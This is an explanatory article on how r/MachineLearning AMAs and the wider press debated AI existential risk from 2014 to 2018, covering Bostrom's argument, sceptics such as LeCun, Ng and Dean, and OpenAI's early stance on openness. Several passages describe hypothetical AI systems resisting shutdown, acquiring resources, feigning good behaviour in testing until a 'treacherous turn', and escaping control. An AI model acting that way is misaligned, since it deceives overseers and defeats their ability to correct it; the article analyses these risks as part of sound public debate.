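# r/MachineLearning debates on AI existential risk, 2014–2018

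## The forum and the events that started the argument

r/MachineLearning is a section of the website Reddit where researchers, engineers and students discuss machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Between 2014 and 2018 several of the field's leading figures went there to answer questions from anyone who cared to ask. In the same years an older worry reached working researchers: that AI might one day pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A philosopher's book, a run of warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, an open letter and the founding of the research company OpenAI all helped to bring it to them.

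### The subreddit

Reddit has thousands of sections, called subreddits. A user starts a thread by posting text or a link, and other users comment underneath. Anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down, and its karma is the number of upvotes minus downvotes, according to *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016). Popular posts move up the page, so votes determine much of what a casual visitor sees.

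TechFeed's *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, 2016* (2017) described the users of r/MachineLearning as ranging from beginners to veteran scientists. Published accounts from the period give no reliable subscriber figure. The closest thing to a survey is *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), which covers 2,550 threads by 5,382 users from r/MachineLearning and two related subreddits, r/artificial and r/datascience, mostly from the winter of 2016–17. Of the posts, 52.8% were questions, and the median post received seven votes.

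The three researchers used software to sort the posts by vocabulary. The largest topic, at 23.3%, was careers in data science. Two others, built around words such as "future", "human", "brain" and "consciousness", made up 11.5% and 9.2%. Those two may well include discussion of AI risk, but a list of frequent words isn't enough to confirm it, and the researchers pooled all three subreddits, so the figures aren't specific to any one of them. The researchers also found the posts more positive in tone than tweets about AI. They measured tone by counting emotional words, which doesn't distinguish frustration over a failed training run from pessimism about humanity's future.

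An AMA, short for "ask me anything", is a thread in which a guest answers users' questions in writing. Reddit was known for its AMAs with actors, politicians and musicians. In January 2014, r/science, a much larger subreddit than r/MachineLearning, started a series for researchers, according to LSE's *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything* (2018). r/MachineLearning also hosted guests from its own field, and these sessions could be unusually large for the subreddit. Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, invited questions in an August 2016 post that received 4,196 votes, the most in the sample that Manikonda and colleagues gathered. A reader's tally, *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016), put the number of questions about education at around 40, or 5% of the total, which implies some 800 questions in all.

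The AMAs are also the best-documented part of the story, because blogs and magazines reprinted the answers. Ordinary threads are much less well documented. There is no known published account of how users discussed the book or the open letter, and nobody seems to have counted their opinions. The data-science site KDnuggets did list the most popular posts each month. Its *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* (2016) gives the top five as an experiment in image synthesis, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, an online course, an open research community and a home-made self-driving toy car. KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, March* (2017) repeats the headline topics for the following winter, which are much the same, and Musk's name appears among them only in connection with Tesla, his car company. But five posts a month are a small sample, and these lists date from two years after the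 book.

The AMA answers are evidence of what the guests thought. The evidence of what users thought comes mainly from their votes, and in the reported votes they favoured discussion of research work. The most popular question to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, was about publishing code, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. At the Google Brain session, the most popular answer described how a team member came up with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

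### Bostrom's argument

The book was *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all fields. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review, set out the four steps in the case for worrying about one.

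1. Machines may come to surpass people. Bostrom read the expert opinion of the day as giving human-level machine intelligence a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, with a great deal of uncertainty either way. Nothing obliges progress to stop at the human level. Engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and speed, none of which they can easily do to a brain.

2. The machine's goals need not be ours. Bostrom had already named this the orthogonality thesis in a paper two years earlier, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*: with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. A system as clever as Einstein could have the final goal of counting blades of grass, and there would be no contradiction in that, however odd it would be in a person.

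3. Most final goals reward the same intermediate ones. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that someone has shut down counts no grass, so a grass-counter has a reason to resist shutdown. It has similar reasons to prevent changes to its goal, to become more capable and to acquire resources. No malice or fear of death comes into it.

4. The rise could be too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, capability may shoot up in what the literature calls an intelligence explosion, and a single project might pull so far ahead that no one else could stop it.

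From these steps, Bostrom concludes that the outcome is likely to be catastrophic unless people take great care over the system's goals beforehand.

The fourth step rests on a simple formula. Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ grows as the effort going into improving it, "optimization power" ($O$), divided by the difficulty of making further improvements, "recalcitrance" ($R$):

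$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

While human engineers do the improving, $O$ depends on how many of them there are and how hard they work. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system itself does most of the work, and $O$ rises with $I$. In the simplest case, $O = cI$ for some constant $c$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If $R$ increases in proportion to $I$, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Which of these to expect depends on how hard the next improvement is for a system that has already made the easy ones, and in 2014 nobody had measured that.

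Early critics disputed this step, and Brundage collected three of their replies. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills that can't all be improved at a single point, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology's progress and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might limit AI research, and perhaps limits human brains too. Brundage granted that the book hardly settled the matter. The first three steps can still hold if AI improves slowly, though people would then have more time to notice and fix a badly chosen goal.

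One of Bostrom's examples, which appears in The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, shows how the steps work together. In it, engineers build a system whose final goal is to make people smile. While the system is weak, its best method might be telling jokes, which pleases the engineers. As it becomes more capable, it could produce smiles more reliably by putting electrodes in everyone's facial muscles. The goal as written allows this because the engineers specified smiles and left out the happiness they had in mind. They would switch the system off if they learned of the plan, so a system that can predict this has a reason to keep telling jokes until no one can stop it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes nearly the same case, an AI built to please its sponsor, and calls the moment when the good behaviour ends a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour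 in testing is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a system with the wrong goal could show it too.

Many rebuttals in the press pointed out how limited the AI of the day was. Brundage thought they missed the point, because the book allowed that highly intelligent systems might be decades away. Its practical claim was that keeping such systems safe is hard enough to justify serious research now. Someone could accept this claim and still doubt the intelligence explosion.

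### From the book to the governors' meeting

The first AMA in the table below took place before the book came out. The others came after Musk began making headlines with the subject.

| Date | In the wider debate | On r/MachineLearning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2014 | | AMA with Yann LeCun, director of Facebook AI Research |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in Britain | |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk's "summoning the demon" remark | |
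| November 2014 | Musk's comment on Edge.org, soon deleted | |
| January 2015 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | |
| March 2015 | | AMA with Jürgen Schmidhuber |
| April 2015 | | AMA with Andrew Ng and Adam Coates of the Chinese company Baidu |
| 11 December 2015 | Announcement of OpenAI | |
| January 2016 | | AMA with the OpenAI team |
| 11 August 2016 | | AMA with the Google Brain team |
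| 15 July 2017 | Musk's speech to US governors | |

LeCun's session is easy to misdate because several reprints give only the day and month. Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups*, a blog post of 16 May 2014, dates it to the day before, two months ahead of the book. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* is almost entirely technical and has nothing on existential risk, but a blogger selected the answers by hand, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody asked.

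Musk made the most quoted remark on the subject that autumn, when he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk also called AI potentially the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and asked for an international regulatory framework.

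Musk's comment on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers publish essays and reply to one another, was more specific. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within "the five year timeframe. 10 years at most." He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, in which he had invested, had no idea how fast the work was moving. The comment then disappeared from the site, but a discussion thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserves the text (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind). Some participants thought the comment was a hoax until one of them found a press report that it was genuine and that Musk planned to write something longer. The wording is vague for a forecast. As the person who started the thread noted, many disasters lie between a computer-driven stock-market crash and an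 out-of-control superintelligence, and Musk didn't say which he meant.

The open letter of January 2015 was much milder than its reputation. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial as well as capable, so that they do what people want. A longer list of research priorities accompanied the letter. According to University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), that list mentions an intelligence explosion only at the end, with some doubt about whether one could happen and a recommendation to study it anyway. Much of the press nonetheless treated the letter as a warning about killer machines. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a technology journalist posting as malachiorion (2015), who had spoken to the institute and to a contributor, accused fellow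 reporters of getting it wrong on purpose. A researcher could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's four steps, so the list of signatures is poor evidence of how many accepted them. Musk gave $10 million for research, and Brundage noted that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre directed by Bostrom.

OpenAI grew out of a dinner in August 2015. Brockman, one of its founders, remembers it as just an idea then, discussed with Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. OpenAI was announced on 11 December. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025) reproduces that day's front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. "Introducing OpenAI" was first with 1,107 points, followed by an article headlined "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over". OpenAI described its purpose more calmly, as a non-profit that would advance "digital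 intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without the need for a financial return. Within weeks, seven of its staff, including Brockman and Sutskever, took questions on Reddit, and Futurism reprinted a selection in *The Best Answers from the OpenAI AMA*.

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and that he had access to the most advanced systems, as Morris (2017) reported for *Fortune*. He wanted government to regulate AI before anything went wrong, because he thought it would be too late by the time people saw robots killing in the street. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* includes responses from five researchers and writers, most of whom said the pressing problems were nearer ones, such as jobs,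 weapons and privacy.

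## Why most researchers were unworried

Users of r/MachineLearning asked LeCun about the dangers of AI before Bostrom's book appeared. One asked about his biggest hopes and fears for AI. Another asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" effort was premature or worth the time. Yudkowsky, a writer, had long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. LeCun's answers were calm, but less dismissive than much of what sceptics said in the press over the next few years.

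### Far off and gradual

LeCun wrote that people were "still very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk, so there was time to work out how to deal with one. He also said the risk should be taken very seriously, as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. When a user asked about hopes and fears, he replied that AI "will not happen one day out of the blue". He said it would arrive gradually, leaving time to draw up rules on matters such as privacy, and would be no more and no less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car.

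The claim that dangerous AI is far off is separate from the claim that it will develop gradually, and the second matters more. A researcher who gets the date wrong by thirty years may still be safe if dangerous behaviour appears first in weak systems, where engineers can study it. If capability jumps, as in Bostrom's intelligence explosion, the decades may pass without any useful warning. LeCun supported the claim of gradual development only by comparing AI with older inventions, most of which couldn't help to improve themselves. The computer, which was also on his list, supports him best, because engineers have long used computers to design better ones and progress has been fast but fairly steady.

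In OpenAI's AMA of January 2016, Andrej Karpathy gave a more detailed argument that artificial general intelligence was far off. A user asked whether he could build it in a few weeks if a genie replaced his graphics card with one from 2050, 2100 or even 3000. In the reply that Futurism reprinted, Karpathy wrote that progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that the genie would supply only the first. A chip from 2100 would let him train existing networks faster and run more experiments, but he would still lack suitable data and test environments, and he wouldn't know what to run. Even if he also had thousands of robots that could gather data instantly, he wrote, he wouldn't know what software to put in them or "what objective to optimize".

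That is a good answer to anyone who predicts AI progress by extrapolating from chip speeds. It is weaker as a forecast, because Karpathy listed what was missing without estimating how long it would take to find. He also thought the data would have to be in a "very specific processed form", not just "out there on the internet somewhere". Large language models later learned mostly from internet text, although developers filter it heavily.

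Researchers were also hard to alarm because they habitually settle arguments with benchmarks, standard tests on which anyone can compare methods. LeCun told users not to be fooled by people who claimed to have solved artificial general intelligence or to have built systems that work like the brain: "Ask them what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet." MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and the error rate is the share of test images that a system labels wrongly. In the answers that FastML selected, LeCun applied this standard to two ventures. He said that a brain-inspired method from the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins had come nowhere near the best results on any serious task, and that the start-up Vicarious was "mostly hype".

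LeCun had learned from experience how much results mattered. Researchers had struggled for years to get work on his speciality, convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns, into the main computer-vision conferences. The networks became dominant once researchers could train very large ones on ImageNet. The habit of judging by results may also explain why Musk's claims to inside knowledge carried so little weight. Vicarious was one of the companies in which Musk had invested to "keep an eye" on AI. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that the company was doing nothing to guard against superintelligence.

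Some of the evidence that AI had far to go came from benchmarks, which measure only current ability. In December 2014, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that software couldn't even pass science tests for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, according to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His institute then offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade test from New York State. Some 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice part alone, according to Carmichael's *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (2016). Three years later the institute's own system, Aristo, scored 91.6% on eighth-grade multiple-choice questions and over 83% on twelfth-grade ones, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019). Although Aristo's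 developers left out questions with diagrams, and its questions may not have matched the contest's exactly, the failure Etzioni had cited didn't last long.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought the sceptics were answering only half of the question. He argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on how far away the problem is. If the danger is $T$ years off and a remedy takes $P$ years to develop, work has to begin within $T - P$ years. LeCun and Karpathy had a rough idea of $T$, but nobody knew $P$. Russell's example was an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, which no one would ignore until 2068. The example slightly favours his side, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's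 orbit, whereas researchers in 2014 could not describe the machine or how it would cause harm.

Russell had also made a historical argument in November 2016, when he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard came up with the nuclear chain reaction. The example is striking, but it is only one case, and AI researchers have a long record of the opposite mistake, expecting advances too soon.

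In practice, sceptics and believers were closer than the headlines suggested. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes LeCun as saying that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for precautions and ethics panels, like the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s. Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work, and neither wanted a panic or a ban. They differed over how soon to prepare, which depended mostly on whether AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to react.

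In 2020, Etzioni made the claim that "we will have time" checkable by listing warning signs. The list, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, includes fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. He considered the full Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, too late to serve as a warning. The list is useful only if the signs come well before the danger and people act on them.

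Some researchers were unworried because they hadn't given the matter much thought. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a student who joined the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning recalls arriving already worried about extinction and curious whether the experts had good reasons for calm. Most had no position. After Bostrom's book came out, Bengio, one of the student's supervisors, attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction. He also argued that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent. An argument on the group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. This is a committed participant's recollection, written about a decade later. Bengio has since come round to the student's view and now campaigns for work on such risks.

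### Harms closer to hand

Other researchers objected to the attention that the distant danger was getting. In the Google Brain AMA of August 2016, Jeff Dean, who led the team, wrote that he wasn't worried about an AI apocalypse, "as I consider that a completely made-up fear". He was concerned instead about the lack of diversity in AI research and in computer science generally. The Lowdown Blog (2016) reprinted a news report that focused on this contrast. ACS's *Why AI Needs Diversity* (2016), a fuller account, adds that Dean was also concerned about "AI safety and policy". In 2016 "safety" could mean anything from preventing accidents with household robots to controlling a superintelligence, so the phrase hardly shows that Dean shared Bostrom's worries, but it does make his answer less sweeping than the quotation that circulated.

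Dean's case for diversity was partly practical. He wrote that people with different expertise and perspectives achieve things together that none of them could do alone, and gave the example of the team's residency programme, which mixed physicists, biologists and neuroscientists with computer scientists. This is a good reason to recruit more widely, but it doesn't bear much on Bostrom's argument, since a diverse team can also give a system a badly chosen goal. Dean's colleague John Giannandrea, Google's head of AI, was blunter the following year, calling the leap to talk of superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" (Fortune, 2017).

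Etzioni made the argument about priorities more directly. According to Carmichael's *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, Etzioni thought Musk's talk of demons and the Terminator distracted the public from the actual issues, which were jobs and privacy. He found it especially galling from somebody who was building self-driving cars. Still, he had signed the open letter, respected Bostrom's research centre, and considered malevolent AI a reasonable subject on a timescale of 50 or 100 years.

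Bostrom conceded a good deal in the same article. He said somebody had to point out the problem to attract money and talent, but that alarm beyond that was counterproductive because it risked alienating AI researchers, who would have to put any safety techniques into practice.

Jobs and privacy had a real advantage as subjects because the systems involved already existed or soon would. An economist could count the jobs, and a regulator could look at what a company did with its data. That is a strong reason to work on jobs and privacy, but it is a reason not to work on superintelligence only if the two kinds of work compete for the same money and attention. Etzioni asserted that they do but did not measure it.

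In the 2014 essay he also objected that the popular vision of dangerous AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting a program to start acting for its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. LeCun drew the same distinction for Popular Science.

The clearest exchange on this point took place on r/science, in an AMA with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had also signed the open letter. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted it. A teacher of AI and robotics described having what they called "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. The teacher would tell students that the media exaggerated the danger, and that the real danger was the same as in any complex code that nobody fully understands, which is unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. In the teacher's view, the software has no motives or evil intentions and only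 optimises, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. The teacher asked Hawking whether it was naive to dismiss "evil AI" in this way.

Hawking agreed that the media often got it wrong, but he treated the teacher's description as the reason for concern. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he said. A superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs.

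The teacher and Hawking both had in mind a program that pursues a written objective with no feelings about it, but they disagreed about how much damage it could do before somebody fixed it. The calculator comparison fails because a calculator carries out one operation and stops, whereas Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns systems that plan many steps ahead. LeCun often said that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered with a short version of Bostrom's thesis, that "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". In fairness to Etzioni and LeCun, very little software in 2014 planned that way, and engineers could choose how much such software to build.

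In the same session, Hawking was asked about mass unemployment. He replied that the outcome would depend on how people shared the wealth machines produced, and that the trend so far was towards greater inequality.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, made the sceptics' most famous comparison, about Mars, in an interview with the website Fusion, not on Reddit. The interview is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) listed it under the same title on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February 2015, before Ng's Reddit AMA on 14 April. Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015) covers careers, courses and network design, but doesn't mention Mars or the risks of AI.

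Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, a colony there might be crowded and polluted, with people dying, and somebody might ask why he didn't care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how to make progress on preventing it.

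As evidence, Ng pointed out that machine translation systems had been trained on far more parallel Chinese and English text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new algorithms. The first inference is sound, but the second is less so, because a system that learns inefficiently can still become an excellent translator if it has enough data and a large enough network.

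Ng's claim also grew broader as he repeated it. In the interview, it was mostly about his own choice of work. At a conference in March 2016, it was about whether to worry at all, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). Ng wrote in an answer for Quora (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*) that fears of killer AI were already causing leaders to misallocate resources to "a phantom" when they should be tackling job displacement. By 2017 he was complaining that hype about evil AI whitewashed job losses, Stanford GSB (2017) reported. An engineer who can't see how to make progress on a problem has a good reason to work on something else, but that doesn't show that nobody can make progress or that the money is being wasted.

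Readers on a forum devoted partly to AI risk noticed the gap in Ng's argument. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one participant pointed out that nobody could sensibly work on crowding on Mars until several other things had happened, so comparing AI risk to it made the whole subject look ridiculous. Another complained that the interview ran together several questions: whether such AI is close, whether it would resemble a Hollywood villain, and whether intelligence brings good goals with it. Ng had answered the first two but not the third. One participant defended him, arguing that "I don't know how to productively work on that" was accurate even for someone who had looked into the issue.

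Russell wrote that researchers were already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival. Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars works only if the danger develops gradually, as LeCun argued, because colonists would see overcrowding build up over generations and could respond. A lack of air would kill them on the first day, so Russell's version applies only if the danger arrives as soon as researchers succeed.

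People could already work on at least one problem in 2015. The research priorities that accompanied the open letter, in passages that *Diary of a Doomer* quotes, described the problem of building a "corrigible" system, one that wouldn't try to avoid being shut down or repurposed. They called the work tractable and cited a paper on several designs, none of which met all the paper's requirements. So researchers could state the problem precisely enough to know that they had failed to solve it. Ng was right on the narrower point that they couldn't test a solution on a real machine, since no system of the time could resist shutdown in any interesting way.

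### Schmidhuber's ants

Jürgen Schmidhuber was as relaxed as the sceptics in his AMA of March 2015, but unlike them he didn't think superintelligence was remote. He told users that the field's explosion was in its "ignition phase", and that by 2035 a small portable device might have the raw computing power of a human brain. He also didn't expect people to stay in charge. "I guess there is no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans," he wrote, in an answer that FastML reprinted.

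Schmidhuber hoped that very intelligent AIs wouldn't care about us. He argued that they would be interested mostly in one another, because creatures take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with, as politicians do in politicians and goats in goats. Humans are much smarter than ants, he said, but exterminate only the few that get into our houses, and all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. He also argued that space would suit robots better than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's light and has oxygen that makes many robots rust. The asteroid belt has material for countless self-replicating factories.

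Seven months later, Hawking also used ants as an example, but reached the opposite conclusion. He told the AI teacher that nobody who builds a hydroelectric dam hates ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". His example is stronger because it accepts Schmidhuber's premise that the more powerful side has no interest in the weaker one, and shows that the ants drown anyway because the engineers want the valley.

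The total weight of ants isn't very reassuring either. There are thousands of ant species across most of the planet, so their total weight can hold up while particular colonies and species disappear, but humans are a single species. Russell noted that chimpanzees survive only because people allow it and that people have already wiped out many other species.

The asteroid belt is the strongest part of the answer. If there is vastly more energy and material elsewhere, a machine has less reason to fight over the Earth. But it would start out here, and would need factories, fuel and launch sites before it could leave. Even with a larger supply elsewhere, the smaller, nearer one would still be worth something, much as people build on anthills despite having plenty of other land.

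Schmidhuber had himself raised a further difficulty when he said that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because once a recipe was public, many people would give their machines goals that partly conflicted with those of humans. When a user reminded him of this and asked whether he still believed it, he referred the user to his optimistic answer and added that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come from other humans, whose similar goals bring them into conflict. But those other humans would also be setting the machines' goals.

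Elsewhere in the AMA he was more guarded. Slate Star Codex quotes an answer in which Schmidhuber called Russell's concerns reasonable and discussed the Gödel machine, his theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is good by its original standard. Its builders would therefore have a chance to set it on the right path at the start. But others could build Gödel machines with different standards, and the machines would compete. He wrote that some goals would suit the physical universe better than others and find a niche in which to survive.

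## The minority who defended alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In these years people usually called it AI safety or the control problem, and few prominent researchers defended it. OpenAI's team did so in its January 2016 AMA, after a user asked whether the new company would have an ethics committee or simply trust its researchers' judgement.

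Sutskever, the research director, replied that OpenAI had a "seed committee" of two, Musk and Altman, and would expand it. He then wrote, in an answer that Futurism reprinted, that the control problem would be "important to solve at some point on the path to very capable AI". He gave the example of a capable robot whose reward function is itself a large neural network, and said it might be difficult to predict what such a robot would want to do.

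He didn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A reward function gives the numerical score that a learning system is trained to maximise. In a video game, the programmer can use the game's points. A household robot has no such number, and nobody can write a rule for "helpful", so an engineer might collect situations that people have rated and train a network to predict the ratings. The network's output then becomes the robot's score.

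People can rate only a limited number of situations, while a capable robot can search through far more. It will settle on whatever the network scores highest, which may be something nobody rated and the network badly misjudges. The better the robot is at searching, the more likely it is to find these mistakes. Engineers can't find them by reading the network, because what it has learned is spread over millions of numbers.

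This example suited r/MachineLearning better than Bostrom's stories did. It involves only a neural network and a reward, both of which the readers worked with, and it doesn't require consciousness or an intelligence explosion. Sutskever said nobody could build such a robot yet, and asked only that the community consider these questions worthwhile even if the problems were decades away. That is compatible with the answer from his colleague Karpathy, who thought artificial general intelligence was far off.

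### Openness against safety

Another user wrote that AI might become very dangerous in "a decade or three", through misuse or by accident, and that too much openness could then be a mistake. The user asked how well OpenAI's culture would equip it to recognise the signs, and what it would do if openness and safety came into conflict.

Brockman, the chief technology officer, answered that only the mission of benefiting humanity was fixed and that everything else, including openness, was a tactic. He said the best tactic for the time being was to publish papers and code, with rare exceptions such as proprietary work for an important partner. If there were an irreconcilable conflict, he said, "we'll prioritize safety". He also promised to be open about any change of approach, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe!"

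The order of priorities is clear enough, but Brockman did not address the part about recognising danger, and his last exception would let OpenAI withhold its reasons along with its research. Outsiders then could not tell whether it was withholding research for safety or to protect a product.

Some people already thought openness was dangerous. Musk and Altman had told the journalist Steven Levy that if a "Dr. Evil" got a powerful AI, everyone else's AIs would keep him in check. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex, that they were worried about the wrong threat. He thought that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, that would be better than we had any right to expect.

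Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead, and he loses that lead if he publishes his work. Under full openness, Dr. Good can hold off building a superintelligence while he tests, but Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch one on, so the most careless group decides how soon one is built.

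The argument assumes that AI will go from weak to superhuman very quickly, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff", and that controlling it will be difficult. He stated both assumptions. If progress is slow and control is easy, many groups will have similar systems, and openness helps stop any one of them from dominating. His main evidence for a hard takeoff came from evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and then only tens of thousands to get to nuclear weapons. The comparison is shaky because most of the second leap came from culture, with people building on what earlier generations had learned. It is better evidence of how fast a civilisation can advance than of how fast a mind can improve.

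His argument about power is better. If one company tried to take over using AI that improved slowly, a government would notice a rival with a quarter of its strength and step in. If the AI improved too fast for a government to react, other people's AIs wouldn't have time to react either. Openness adds little in either case. This argument leaves out a slow concentration of power that the government tolerates or profits from, which was a common worry even among people who took AI risk seriously. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that the AI safety community was divided over openness, and that many people had good reason to fear letting a few create AGI and choose its values.

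Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. That would rule out a careless amateur with a laptop, but Alexander's hypothetical Dr. Amoral had a supercomputer. A forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, went further than Alexander, arguing that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous merely by becoming a credible rival and so creating a race, and that OpenAI's published results would help others who cared less about safety to join the race.

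### What the founders told one another

Alexander's post soon reached OpenAI. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, emailed the link to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building the technology. He wrote that the company's name was a promise to spread the benefits of AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange from court documents.

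In the AMA that month, Sutskever explained the name in almost the same words. He also told users that if OpenAI made a discovery that was easy to use maliciously, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute it. This warned them that openness had limits, but he presented secrecy as a response to an unusual discovery, whereas in the email it was the expected course, and he didn't mention recruitment.

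The founders had never planned to share everything. In a June 2015 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk and said he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Yet in December he told Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Brockman was more careful the following March, when a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted a reply saying that this was best in the short term but that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The founders weren't hiding a plan to close up. They generally gave the qualifications when asked directly,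 but left them out of the launch publicity.

OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email in response to a lawsuit from Musk, to show that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email shows this, but the quotation in the body of the company's post ends just before the words about recruitment, which make the early openness look partly like a way to hire people.

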